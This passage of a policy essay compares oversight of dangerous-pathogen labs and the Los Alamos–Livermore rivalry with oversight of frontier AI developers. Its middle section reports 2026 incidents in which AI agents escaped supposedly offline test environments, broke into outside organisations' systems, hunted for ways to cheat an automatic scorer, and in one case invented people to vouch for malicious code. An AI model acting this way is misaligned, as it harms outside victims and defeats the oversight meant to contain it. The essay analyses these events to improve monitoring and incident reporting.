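Enforcement has also been weak against government violators. *Select Agent Program*, an encyclopedia article, cites testimony by Gregory Demske of the health department's inspector general's office that CDC had referred 68 cases to the office since the 2002 law. The office had found violations in 30 of them. It sent notices of violation to five federal bodies, three universities and two private organizations, but had not fined any federal agency.

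### Whether more laboratories meant more danger

After the 2001 anthrax letters, federal spending on defence against biological attack grew many times over, and much of it went into new laboratories. GAO counted 415 registered high-containment laboratories in 2004 and 1,362 in 2008, with some organizations having several. In 2008, a congressional commission on weapons of mass destruction reported that nearly 15,000 people were cleared to handle listed agents.

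Critics thought this response was perverse, because the FBI's main suspect was an American biodefence scientist with authorized access, and the government had reacted by giving thousands more people similar access. Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, was one of the most persistent critics. GAO argued more generally in 2009 that every high-containment laboratory carries some risk of an accident or misuse by an insider, so the national risk rises with the number of laboratories, even if each one is well run.

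Defenders replied that the country had been badly short of laboratory capacity in 2001, when public health laboratories struggled with a flood of suspicious powders. The new laboratories could diagnose outbreaks faster and test vaccines and drugs, and they opened under much stricter rules than Fort Detrick had in 2001. CDC scientists counted 639 reported releases from 2004 to 2010, or about 91 a year, and the number rose to 273 in 2024. Because the number of registered organizations fell over that period, the increase probably reflects more complete reporting, especially by hospitals, rather than more accidents.

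The absence of attacks since 2001 is weaker evidence for the defenders' case than it seems. If people with access carried out one attack every 20 years on average, the chance of seeing none in a given 20 years would still be about 37 percent. Two decades without an attack make a much higher rate unlikely, but they can't rule out rare, catastrophic attacks.

Critics have a stronger case on accidents, which are common enough to be counted. But their remedy has already partly happened. By 2024 the number of people with access was about 40 percent below the commission's figure. Nobody seems to have tried to work out the right number, however. In 2009 GAO complained that no federal agency was responsible for deciding how many high-containment laboratories the country needed, or even for knowing how many there were, because those without listed agents did not have to register. It found the same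 in 2013.

### Divided oversight

GAO's later reports mostly examined the regulators. Its 2016 report covered cases in which laboratories wrongly believed they had killed a dangerous pathogen. The Select Agent Program knew of 10 such cases between 2003 and 2015, and GAO found 11 more. Laboratories had reported some of these under other headings, and the programme had no consistent way of identifying them, so it could not see that Dugway's mistake was part of a pattern.

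In 2017 GAO found that the programme was not fully independent, because CDC and the Agriculture Department both run laboratories that it regulates. The two had reduced the conflict by having the Agriculture Department inspect CDC's laboratories, but GAO thought they had not properly assessed the remaining risks. Britain gives this job to a separate safety regulator that does no research of this kind itself. GAO also doubted that inspectors spent enough of their time on the riskiest work.

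In January 2023 GAO found that the health department had not clearly defined which projects needed its extra review for work that could create a germ with pandemic potential. The funding agency decided which projects to refer for that review, and it had referred only a handful since 2017.

GAO's *Public Health Preparedness*, released in October 2026, called for action on the biosecurity risks of how federal agencies dispose of unneeded laboratory equipment. A layered oversight system can easily miss such risks if no single layer was set up to check for them.

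### The 2024 policy and its replacement

In May 2024 the White House science office published a policy meant to unify the funders' reviews. It defined two categories of risky research: work on dangerous agents that others could misuse, and work on germs that could cause a pandemic, especially attempts to enhance them. Scientists would identify such projects, their institutions would assess them, and the funder would decide, with a further department-level review for the second category. Institutions had a year to prepare.

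Universities had spent a year preparing for the 2024 policy, which was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. On 5 May President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told agencies to stop funding "dangerous gain-of-function research" (work that gives a germ dangerous new properties) and ordered a replacement policy within 120 days. NIH withdrew its instructions for carrying out the 2024 policy. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*, by 9 May no other agency had told institutions how it would apply the order.

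The new deadline passed without a policy (Reason, 2025). The replacement, *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), came on 20 July 2026, more than 14 months after the order. It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and is likely to have any of seven outcomes, such as helping a germ spread or evade treatment. It also bans funding for life-science research in countries of concern.

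Under the July policy, a scientist must first state in writing whether a proposal might fall under the ban, and an official at the institution certifies the statement. If the work might qualify, an institutional review panel of at least five experts, free of conflicts of interest, helps assess the risks and plan safeguards. The proposal then goes to a single independent review body for the whole government, which has about 90 days to make a recommendation to the funder. A scientist whose funded work unexpectedly falls under the ban must stop and report it within 24 hours. Violators can lose federal life-science money for up to five years, and a false statement can also lead to a case under the False Claims Act, as it can for defence contractors.

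The independent body may audit up to 25 percent of the statements in which scientists report nothing risky. At that maximum, a scientist who filed one false statement a year would have a 68 percent chance of facing at least one audit within four years. Auditing at that rate would improve on relying entirely on honesty, but the policy sets no minimum, so the actual rate could be close to zero.

The July policy replaced a list of agents, which would miss new germs, with a description of risks that requires judgement to apply. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, thought the policy could turn out too lax or too strict in practice, according to 虎嗅网's Chinese article *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026). Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University thought it was intended to chill all research on infectious disease. The article also reports that about 40 projects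 suspended in 2025 remain suspended, around half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable.

The law on listed agents and NIH's amended 1976 guidelines, with their biosafety committees, are fully in force in December 2026. The funding ban applies in principle, but the arrangements for implementing it are incomplete. The independent body was due by 18 October, and guidance for institutions was due by 17 November under one part of the policy and by January under another. The government does not appear to have announced either the body or the guidance. Until both exist, NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) keeps the suspended projects on hold.

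NIH is also rewriting its guidelines. A draft from August would extend them to nearly all biomedical laboratory work that poses hazards to human health, genetic or not. Institutions would need NIH to approve their safety arrangements every four years, and would publish their committees' membership instead of submitting it annually. NIH took comments until 19 October and has not yet finalized the text.

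### What carries over to AI

At frontier AI developers, staff also decide whether their own company's models are dangerous and whether the safeguards are good enough, apart from the outside audits that some companies have accepted. A biosafety committee at least has outside members and must report to NIH, while federal law requires nothing similar of an AI company. The biological record suggests that such committees are useful for catching ordinary mistakes but poor at stopping work that the institution badly wants to do. I expect the same would be true of a safety committee at a company racing to release a model.

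The limits of funding conditions are a bigger problem for AI than for the life sciences. Under the July policy, laboratories that take no federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. That gap is tolerable in the life sciences because research there depends heavily on federal grants, although it leaves out a good deal of company research. Frontier AI is mostly privately funded, so a government could attach similar conditions to the Genesis awards and reach hundreds of universities and companies, yet have no authority over the training runs that matter most.

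The Select Agent Program is the better model for protecting weights, because its rules apply to whoever holds the dangerous material. A similar law could require every holder of frontier weights to register, name each person with access, accept inspections and get permission before sending a copy to anyone else. The scale is manageable, since the programme already oversees 230 organizations, while probably no more than a few dozen organizations, including cloud companies, hold the weights of a closed frontier model. The regulator should not be an agency that runs its own AI projects, or it would repeat the conflict of interest that GAO found at CDC. The Energy Department would therefore be an awkward choice, because it directs the Genesis Mission.

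Any such system would still depend on people reporting their own accidents, which they do only if they expect fair treatment. Texas A&M University failed to report a laboratory infection in 2006, and federal regulators learned of it the next year only after the Sunshine Project obtained the university's records. The university later paid a $1 million penalty. Heavy penalties deter negligence but also discourage reporting, and this effect would be strong for a developer that could lose its best model after an honest report. One answer is to punish concealment much more severely than accidents, and to publish totals without naming laboratories, as the programme's annual reports do.

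The comparison is weaker in other respects. An escaped germ may eventually make someone ill, but a developer may never learn that its model weights were stolen. Outside testers can use a model through an interface without holding the weights, whereas scientists who study a live germ generally need the germ itself. AI oversight can therefore keep the list of holders much shorter than biology can. However, closing a laboratory for some weeks mainly delays research, while switching off a popular model cuts off its customers and costs its developer a lot of money, so a regulator would face far more pressure not to enforce the rules.

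AI also changes much faster. Most of the listed germs have been on the list for years, but a threshold for a "frontier" model can be out of date within months. In 2024, the Select Agent Program approved a registration submitted in 2019, and a model that waited that long for its certificate would be obsolete when the certificate arrived.

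## The AI agent break-ins of 2026 and the oversight of several developers

In 2026, AI models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta broke into outside organizations' systems during tests of their hacking skills, although nobody had told them to attack real targets. Developers run such tests to find out how dangerous a model could be. They usually switch off the filters that stop customers from using the model for attacks, because the filters would hide what it can do.

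Supporters of a single AI project see the break-ins as evidence that more developers mean more places for a test to go wrong. Supporters of several developers can answer that rivals, victims and outside investigators revealed the break-ins, which could have stayed hidden under one secret project.

### The break-ins

The largest break-in hit Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. In July OpenAI was testing an internal research model and a public one, GPT-5.6 Sol, on hacking tasks in an environment meant to have no internet access. The agents, copies of a model that work through a task on their own, escaped the environment and took credentials and private code from Hugging Face. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, counted roughly 1,200 agents that exchanged messages and about 700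 that joined the attack. The agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The test's designers estimate that 30 to 40 percent of its targets can't be broken in the intended way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to cheat.

Most of the other break-ins happened in tests built by Irregular, a security company that works for several developers. The models in these tests had internet access that they should not have had. In one test, the made-up target company shared its name with a real website, and models from more than one developer attacked that website.

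The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) had deliberately given models internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, one agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The project's human maintainer rejected the code.

| Test | When it happened | Who noticed | When the public learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's own | July | Hugging Face | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July |
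| Anthropic models at Irregular, three incidents | From April | Anthropic, 23–24 July | 30 July |
| Anthropic model at Irregular, fourth incident | January | Anthropic, August | September |
| OpenAI models at Irregular | By late July | Irregular, which told OpenAI on 29 July | 4 August |
| Anthropic and OpenAI models at AISI | 25–28 July | AISI, 28 July | 4 August |
| Meta model at Irregular | By early August | Unclear | 5 August |
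| Google models at Irregular | May | Unclear | September |

### Eight weeks of warnings at OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to stop its agents earlier. On 26 May one of its teams saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. A monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, and the staff on duty traced the activity to a hacking test but let it continue. On 5 July responders found that agents had taken control of a shared software service. They shut it down and fixed some weaknesses, and the tests resumed two days later. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not understand that the agents were communicating with each other.

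The attack on Hugging Face's internal systems lasted from 11 to 13 July. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, OpenAI contacted it as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI connected the two events only on 20 July, after another alarm, and announced its role the next day. It later stopped all training and use of the research model.

A single project could easily make the same mistake. The people who saw the warnings worked for the same company as those who could have acted on them, and a national project would have more teams for a warning to pass through. But Hugging Face was an outsider and free to publish, whereas a secret government project could have asked it to keep quiet. Hugging Face's investigation also turned up the name of an OpenAI server, which it reported to OpenAI, so it might eventually have identified the attacker.

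### One tester, four developers

Four competing developers had trouble with the same tester, a clear example of a common-cause failure. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) traced the incidents at Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI to Irregular, and Kerns's *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (2026) traced Google's to the same company. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* attributes the main problem to a single test scenario. But Anthropic's first three incidents came from three different scenarios, so the open connection was probably the more important fault.

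Irregular checks that the company names it makes up don't belong to real companies, but it missed an obscure website. It usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete a set of tests, which leaves little time for checking. More developers releasing more models would put more pressure on the few companies that do this work.

The chance of a break-in depends more on the number of tests than on the number of developers. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports break-ins in six of 141,006 runs, or about one in 23,500. If runs were independent, a developer that did 5,000 would have a 19 percent chance of at least one break-in. For 20,000 runs the chance would be 57 percent, whether four developers did 5,000 each or one project did them all. The true chances are somewhat lower, because four of Anthropic's six runs were repeats of one scenario.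 Merging developers therefore reduces this risk only if the merged project runs fewer tests in total.

The design of a test matters even more. At AISI, agents broke the rules in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 percent, nearly 2,000 times Anthropic's rate. The comparison is rough because AISI counted any unsanctioned action, while Anthropic counted only break-ins. But AISI gave the agents internet access without telling them how they were allowed to use it, and in some runs led them to believe that the task had no permitted solution.

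### What rivals and outsiders brought to light

Anthropic began searching its records two days after OpenAI's announcement and found its first three incidents within a day. The earliest had gone unnoticed since April. Anthropic at first reached two of the three victims, and neither had noticed anything. It told Irregular about the incidents on 27 July, and Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had done something similar. Meta announced its incident a week later.

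Without the attack on Hugging Face, these incidents might have remained unknown for much longer. A single project would have no rivals whose announcements could prompt it to search its own records. It would also have to rely on its victims to notice the break-ins, and Anthropic's victims did not notice theirs.

Google's case is the main evidence against relying on rivals. Its models entered three companies' systems in May, but the public learned about it only in September, when the *Wall Street Journal* reported the break-ins and Google confirmed them. TechSpot's *Gemini hacked three companies during security tests* (2026) criticized Google for keeping quiet for months. *Meta AI breaches external firm during security testing sandbox error* (Huo, 2026) called Meta's first statement "very brief and vague". Irregular waited for the customers involved to comment before it published its own account,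 a practice that lets the slowest customer decide when the public hears about a shared fault.

AISI's response shows that a government body can be open about its own failures. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of finding it and published an account a week later. However, AISI exists partly to warn the public about such behaviour, while a project racing China would have strong reasons to classify an incident like this.

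### What the investigators could see

OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, the independent evaluator, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, to investigate the Hugging Face attack. The three spent six days at OpenAI's offices, interviewed nine of its researchers and received about 1,300 unredacted records of agents' actions and written reasoning. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

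OpenAI set the dates the outside reviewers could cover and could remove any non-public information from their report. The reviewers could tell readers whether OpenAI removed anything important, and they reported no important removals beyond those they marked. The review did not cover the earlier incidents during training, the later attack on OpenAI's own systems, or how OpenAI handled the incident, so the public knows about the missed warnings mainly from OpenAI.

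Wijk and colleagues acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some of their decisions about wording and redactions, but they stood by their conclusions. An investigator who needs the company's permission to return can't be fully independent. Critics wanted something closer to the US National Transportation Safety Board, which has the legal right to investigate plane crashes.

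The three investigators could not read all the records themselves, as many ran to millions of words, so they gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5 percent of the agents in the attack. The reading agents made mistakes and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents they were reading about. The investigators saw no sign that the reading agents had lied but could not rule it out.

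Anthropic's case shows why outsiders are useful even when a company investigates itself in good faith. Its first search missed the fourth incident, and staff found the missing records while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. In July, it had considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, because the models had believed they were in a simulation. By September, it thought the models had tended to explain away evidence that the targets were real.

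METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader than the one with OpenAI. It lasts eight weeks, with an option to extend, and lets employees share confidential information. AISI also planned to have METR review its incident.

### The urn argument

The philosopher Nick Bostrom compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, one of which might destroy the civilization that drew it. Critics of Forethought's case for several AI projects used this comparison to argue for fewer. Each project that builds a very capable AI draws a ball, and some balls are systems that would work against people. The critics think attacking is much easier than defending, so one bad system could cause a catastrophe even if several good ones already existed. If each project has an independent 5 percent chance of building such a system, the chance that at least one does is 14 percent with three projects, 26 percent with six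 and 92 percent with fifty.

Competition could also make each draw more dangerous, because developers that fear losing have a reason to skip safety work.

One reply is that regulation can limit the number of draws while leaving the developers separate. A government could require approval for each large training run and refuse those that look unsafe. Critics answer that a regulator this powerful would amount to a central project. But a licensing office that can stop training runs doesn't hold the models, so it can't use them to seize power.

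The number of draws also depends on the number of training runs, not the number of organizations. Six companies that share one base model may draw only once or twice, fewer than the six draws of a single project that trains six models.

The 5 percent calculation assumes that the projects' failures are independent, which the break-ins make doubtful. Models from four developers misbehaved in similar ways in one tester's environment. If developers use similar methods, an additional developer adds less danger than the formula implies, but it is also less likely to discover a safer design.

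Supporters of having several projects add that one careful developer could help all the others, by finding a way to make AI safe that they can copy or by proving that ordinary training methods are dangerous. Critics doubt that companies would share such valuable methods, and expect the evidence of danger to be unclear. The supporters' argument is more convincing while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe, but the urn argument becomes much stronger once a single model could cause one.

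### The rules so far

The White House has relied on voluntary promises. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, Reuters reported this month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month after that deadline, so the first auditors will start before they know exactly what to check. The companies also choose their own auditors, which creates the same conflict of interest as in defence contractors' security assessments.

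The government also tests some models itself. In May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, adding to earlier agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic. The announcement later disappeared from the department's website, according to Fortune (2026).

None of the three major proposals in Congress has become law. According to the newsletter Transformer, each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

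- Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards.
- Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and make developers liable when their models harm third parties in ways nobody intended. Most of it would take 18 months to start.

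Requiring approval before release would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI never intended to release the model that did most of it. Evaluators inside the company might have noticed the warnings in May and June. Liability would give developers a financial reason to look for incidents that their victims have missed.

The European Commission has the strongest powers now in force. Since August it has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in the European Union, and fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as this month. Some lawyers argue that the law's exemption for research covers tests like these, so the cases could settle what powers the Commission has over a model before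 it goes on sale.

### Oversight of fifty performers

There appears to be no public count of people qualified to evaluate frontier models, and no agreed definition of "qualified". However, the same few organizations work with several developers. METR investigated OpenAI, agreed to investigate Anthropic and was discussing a review with AISI, while Irregular tested models for at least four developers. All six companies in the accord need auditors by the same date.

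Evaluators have to do a fixed amount of work for each new developer before they can learn anything. The METR and Redwood team had to return to OpenAI twice, partly to clarify how OpenAI had assembled the data and partly to get a more complete set. Evaluators would have to repeat this work at every company that keeps records its own way, and a common format could save much of it.

If a team of three spent eight weeks a year at each performer, fifty performers would need about 26 full-time evaluators. This estimate is low because it allows for only one review a year and no unplanned work. A permanent team of five at each performer would take 250 people with skills that the developers are also eager to hire.

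Most performers don't need that much attention. When OpenAI repeated its test with the instructions and software used in its public product, its models' tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold. Anthropic found that the filters on one of its public models would have blocked its three main incidents. These are the companies' own measurements, but they suggest that a university team using a model through an ordinary interface poses far less danger of this kind than a tester working with the filters off.

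A register of weight holders, like the one for dangerous germs, should therefore also list everyone who runs a frontier model without its usual safeguards. It would include Irregular and AISI even if neither held a copy of the weights. If ten of the fifty performers were on the register, a permanent team of five at each would take 50 people. Sending one evaluator to each of the other 40 for two weeks a year would take about two more. These evaluators could also check whether anyone had secretly built loyalties into a model.

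The overseer would also need to hear about incidents directly. Fifty performers would need 1,225 separate channels to warn each other directly, but only 50 to report to one office, which could then warn everyone using the same tester. Anthropic took about three days to start notifying its victims and Irregular, while AISI took six days to tell OpenAI. A 72-hour rule like the one for defence contractors would have required Google to tell the overseer soon after learning of its incident, whatever it chose to tell the public.

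Sharing testing companies saves scarce expertise, but one company's mistake can affect every performer that uses it. If fifty performers were split equally among three testing companies, a fault like Irregular's could affect 16 or 17 of them at once. Having two companies test each of the most dangerous models would make a faulty test easier to spot, but it would also double the demand for qualified testers for those models.

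## The two US nuclear weapons laboratories: a second performer as insurance

In September 1952 the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over the US bomb programme after the war, opened a second weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, to work alongside Los Alamos. The government created this rival on purpose, whereas rival AI developers grew out of a market. The two laboratories still share the design of the country's warheads and check each other's work. Their 74 years together are good evidence of what a government gains by paying two performers to do the same job.

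### Why the government wanted a rival

The Soviet Union's first atomic test, in August 1949, started the argument over a second weapons laboratory. Edward Teller, a physicist who had pressed for a hydrogen bomb since the war, thought the country was doing too little to develop one and lobbied for a laboratory to compete with Los Alamos. *Creating the Nuclear Weapons Laboratory at Livermore* (Hacker, 1993), by Livermore's own historian, names the two leading opponents as Gordon Dean, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, and J. Robert Oppenheimer, who chaired its advisory committee. Opponents feared that a rival would draw scientists away from Los Alamos and hurt morale there. Oppenheimer's committee also disliked the work Teller had in mind. In October 1951 it recommended testing a thermonuclear device but still opposed further thermonuclear research, according to *The Second Weapons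 Lab* (Physics and History, 2020).

The Air Force backed Teller in late 1951. Hacker thinks the usual story, which sets Teller and the Air Force against Oppenheimer, leaves out what made a second laboratory practical. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, was already using a former naval air station at Livermore to build a giant accelerator for making plutonium. His young physicists had also just made a difficult measurement at a thermonuclear test in the Pacific. Oppenheimer and Dean later testified that the ready site and staff had helped to change their minds. The accelerator failed, and the AEC dropped it in August 1952.

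Livermore therefore opened cheaply, with 123 people and a first-year budget of $600,000. The National Academies' *Peer Review and Design Competition in the NNSA National Security Laboratories* (2015) describes the laboratory as a source of competition and a "risk-reduction step" that made the country's designers less likely to all have the same blind spots. The risk-reduction purpose was probably clearer in hindsight, since Hacker found that neither the AEC nor the University of California, which ran the laboratory, worried much about formal mission statements. A government that wants a second AI performer has the same advantage that Lawrence offered, because several companies already have the staff and the computing clusters.

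### Failed tests and rival designs

Livermore's first two bombs, in March and April 1953, each yielded about 0.2 kilotons, roughly a hundredth of the Nagasaki bomb, according to the test list in Tri-Valley CAREs' *Before Above-Ground Testing Was Banned* (2025). Los Alamos's director, Norris Bradbury, asked, "Where are the new ideas?" (Physics and History's *Koon* (2020)). Livermore's first thermonuclear device also fell far short in April 1954. Livermore had its first success on 1 March 1955, two and a half years after it opened. By then it had well over a thousand staff and an annual budget of $14 million.

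The Navy assigned Livermore the warhead for its Polaris submarine missile in 1957, and by the end of the 1960s Livermore had designed most of the warheads in the strategic stockpile, according to *A Short History of the Laboratory at Livermore* (1998), published in the laboratory's own magazine, *Science & Technology Review*. The two laboratories held more than 50 formal design competitions during the Cold War. The National Academies committee credits the rivalry with safer explosives and with much smaller and lighter warheads, which made submarine missiles practical. When a test failed, the laboratories shared the results so that both could learn.

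Rivals also caught mistakes that a laboratory had reasons to overlook. In the 1980s Livermore promoted an X-ray laser, powered by a nuclear explosion, that was supposed to destroy missiles in flight. Teller argued for it vigorously, and President Reagan's missile defence programme gave it political support. Los Alamos showed that the concept would not work. But a rival's criticism can also be wrong. At the end of the Cold War, Livermore scientists concluded that the W88, a Los Alamos warhead, was unsafe and advised against building it. According to Washington Monthly, they were mistaken.

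Los Alamos tested the first hydrogen bomb in November 1952, two months after Livermore opened. Washington Monthly also cites historians who think competition gave the United States the hydrogen bomb sooner, but these dates make that doubtful. The prospect of a rival may have hurried Los Alamos, but Livermore's own designs came too late to help.

### What the second laboratory cost

Livermore grew from 3,000 employees and a budget of $55 million in 1958 to 8,200 employees and $896 million in 1988. These figures overstate the cost of duplication because they include work on fusion energy, lasers and medicine. *Warhead politics*, Sybil Francis's 1995 thesis on the laboratories' rivalry, describes an informal mandate against duplicating each other's work, which was one reason they adopted different approaches to the same mission.

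A second laboratory also gave foreign spies a second place to look for complete warhead designs. The main cases since the 1970s concern China:

- The FBI suspected a Livermore engineer of passing China information on the neutron bomb. He resigned in 1981, and prosecutors never charged him. One of the FBI agents on the case later ran counterintelligence at Livermore and resigned in 2003 over an affair with an FBI informant whom the bureau had come to suspect of working for China.
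- Peter Lee, a physicist who had worked at both laboratories, pleaded guilty in 1997 to telling Chinese scientists secrets about simulating nuclear explosions with lasers. He spent a year in a halfway house.
- Wen Ho Lee, a Los Alamos scientist, copied weapons codes onto portable tapes. Prosecutors charged him with 59 counts in 1999, after an investigation into how China had learned about the W88, but not with espionage. He spent nine months in solitary confinement before pleading guilty to one count, and the judge apologized to him.

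Investigators never established who gave China the W88 information. Documents with the same details had gone to hundreds of addresses in the government, the armed forces and contractors, so the source may have been outside both laboratories.

The known cases are too few to show whether two laboratories leaked more than one would have. But the review system probably exposed each design to more people, since a Livermore scientist has to know a Los Alamos warhead well to judge it. AI developers can avoid some of this exposure by testing each other's models through an interface, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with their public models in 2025.

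### How the laboratories check each other's warheads

Before 1992, the two laboratories usually settled arguments with a nuclear test. The United States stopped testing that year, so the laboratories now rely on computer simulations, smaller experiments and each other's judgement. Every year the directors of Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia, the laboratory responsible for the non-nuclear parts, each write an assessment of the warheads in their care. The commander of US Strategic Command writes a fourth, according to Sandia Lab News (2025).

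Los Alamos's director recalled in *The state of the nuclear stockpile* (Mason, 2021) that the first of these letters, in the mid-1990s, were only a few pages long and drew heavily on recent tests. The reports are due by 1 December. Under the schedule GAO described in 2007, the president receives them by 1 March and forwards them to Congress by 15 March.

A director's letter draws on two kinds of independent check. A team at the rival laboratory assesses each of the director's warheads with its own methods and computer models, and reports directly to the director. A "red team" with members from all three laboratories then challenges the assessment, as the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* requires. In fiscal 2025 Livermore completed the 30th annual cycle, in which each laboratory formally reviewed the other's weapons, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory (2026).

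The method works because the two laboratories simulate warheads differently. For example, they have used different models of how plutonium behaves under pressure. If they get similar results, each has more reason to trust its own, and if they disagree, they look for the cause. The National Academies committee found that comparing the plutonium models had settled some long-standing differences. A British reviewer who had not worked on weapons systems also helped by finding a mathematical error that Sandia's own reviews of a safety device had missed.

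These reviews are also fairly easy to accept, because the findings go to the director who asked for them and no money depends on the result. A design contest in the 2000s, for the Reliable Replacement Warhead, went badly by comparison. Each team had to criticize the other's design in front of officials from the Pentagon and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which oversees the laboratories. The criticism improved both designs but caused years of resentment and mistrust, and Congress cancelled the programme before either team had built a prototype. The committee recommended letting rivals review each other's designs and answer the criticism before officials see the results. A similar rule for AI would need a deadline for telling the overseer, so that a developer could not withhold bad news.

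The laboratories have also shown that one can take over the other's work. In 2001 Livermore became responsible for the W80, a cruise missile warhead designed by Los Alamos. Its team first had to study the whole design, and Los Alamos then reviewed Livermore's work. Livermore is now preparing an updated version, due to enter production in September 2027. A handover like this takes years even when nothing has gone wrong, and it would be much harder if the original designers were unavailable.

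The two laboratories are less independent than they look. The University of California ran both until the mid-2000s. In 2007 GAO reported that accidents and safety violations had contributed to temporary shutdowns of facilities at both laboratories in 2004 and 2005, and blamed persistent safety problems largely on long-standing management weaknesses. Staff now often move between the laboratories, and the National Academies committee heard concerns that shared codes and methods could make their judgements less independent. Since then NNSA has launched a central classified computing system for the whole weapons complex, with Livermore as its main data centre. The laboratories also depend largely on the same factories, so Livermore has planned production of its next missile warhead to limit overlap with one from Los Alamos.

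### Whether rivals would sabotage a leader

An accident usually hits one performer, whether or not it is leading, but a saboteur would choose the leader. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argued in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage would shape the whole AI race. If one country seemed about to build AI far beyond human ability, its rivals would fear permanent domination and try to stop it. They could start with spying and covert sabotage of training runs, then move on to open cyberattacks or strikes on data centres. Knowing this, each country would hold back from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and colleagues call this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

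The argument counts against a Manhattan Project for AI. A single compound in the desert would be easy to find and attack, and building one would signal the intention that rivals fear. Covert sabotage might also look like an ordinary fault, so the victim might not know it had been attacked.

Critics doubt that the threat would keep the peace. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, compare it with nuclear deterrence, partly building on *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary. A missile launch is unmistakable, but AI improves gradually, and nobody has agreed where the line is. An attack on a data centre might also fail, or only delay the work until the owner rebuilt. The attacking country could face severe retaliation, since the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to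 a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. *The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* adds that the strategy makes miscalculation more likely because it lacks a stable equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing course alone.

In a comment on Wildeford and Delaney's article, a defender of MAIM proposed thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help as a clearer line. The commenter thought this would probably take months and that rivals would notice. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) also argue that no superpower would stay passive while a rival built an insurmountable lead.

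The critics have the better case on whether mutual threats would be stable. But if deterrence fails, countries may actually carry out the sabotage, so anyone planning an AI programme still has to decide whether several performers would be harder to stop than one.

### Harder to sabotage or only harder to see

Spreading the work protects best against an open attack. The largest American training sites are few, well known and easy to find in satellite photographs. They include OpenAI's in Abilene, Texas, xAI's around Memphis, and the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. But to stop American frontier AI, an attacker would have to hit several of them in different states, and each strike would raise the risk of war.

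Covert sabotage through suppliers is different because there are even fewer suppliers than sites. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips, including those that Google and Amazon design to reduce their dependence on Nvidia. Three companies make nearly all the fast memory that the chips need, and one Dutch company, ASML, sells the machines that print the chips' finest patterns. A blockade of Taiwan would mainly delay the next models, since chips already in use would keep working. But a flaw hidden in widely used equipment could stop several clusters at once. Harris and Harris expect that moving the vulnerable supply chains to the United States would take years.

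Such sabotage has happened before. Around 2009 the Stuxnet computer worm reached Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, apparently through the plant's contractors. It damaged centrifuges by changing their speed while the operators' screens looked normal. A second plant with the same control system could have been damaged in the same way. One with different equipment might have escaped, and its better results would have given the engineers at Natanz a reason to suspect more than bad parts. Separate AI developers can help each other detect sabotage in the same way, but only if they compare results.

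Wildeford and Delaney point out that distributed training could also make AI projects harder to see and disrupt. This may help a defender, but a rival that can't tell how close a hidden project is to succeeding may assume the worst and attack early. The commenter who defended MAIM suggested that countries might agree to concentrate their computing power and be open about it, so that everyone's projects stay vulnerable. Few governments would accept this willingly, but the danger of a panicked attack is real.

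The effect of spreading AI work depends on what the programme spreads. Several complete performers at known sites are harder to stop than one. Splitting a single training run among hidden sites mainly makes it harder to detect, and if every site is essential, an attacker who finds one can stop the whole run.

Harris and Harris describe a worse scenario, in which China watches an American laboratory approach superintelligence, steals what it needs, quietly sabotages the laboratory and has its own companies finish the work. Extra performers would reduce the harm from sabotage, because the others could carry on, but they would also make the theft easier.

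### How much insurance each extra performer buys

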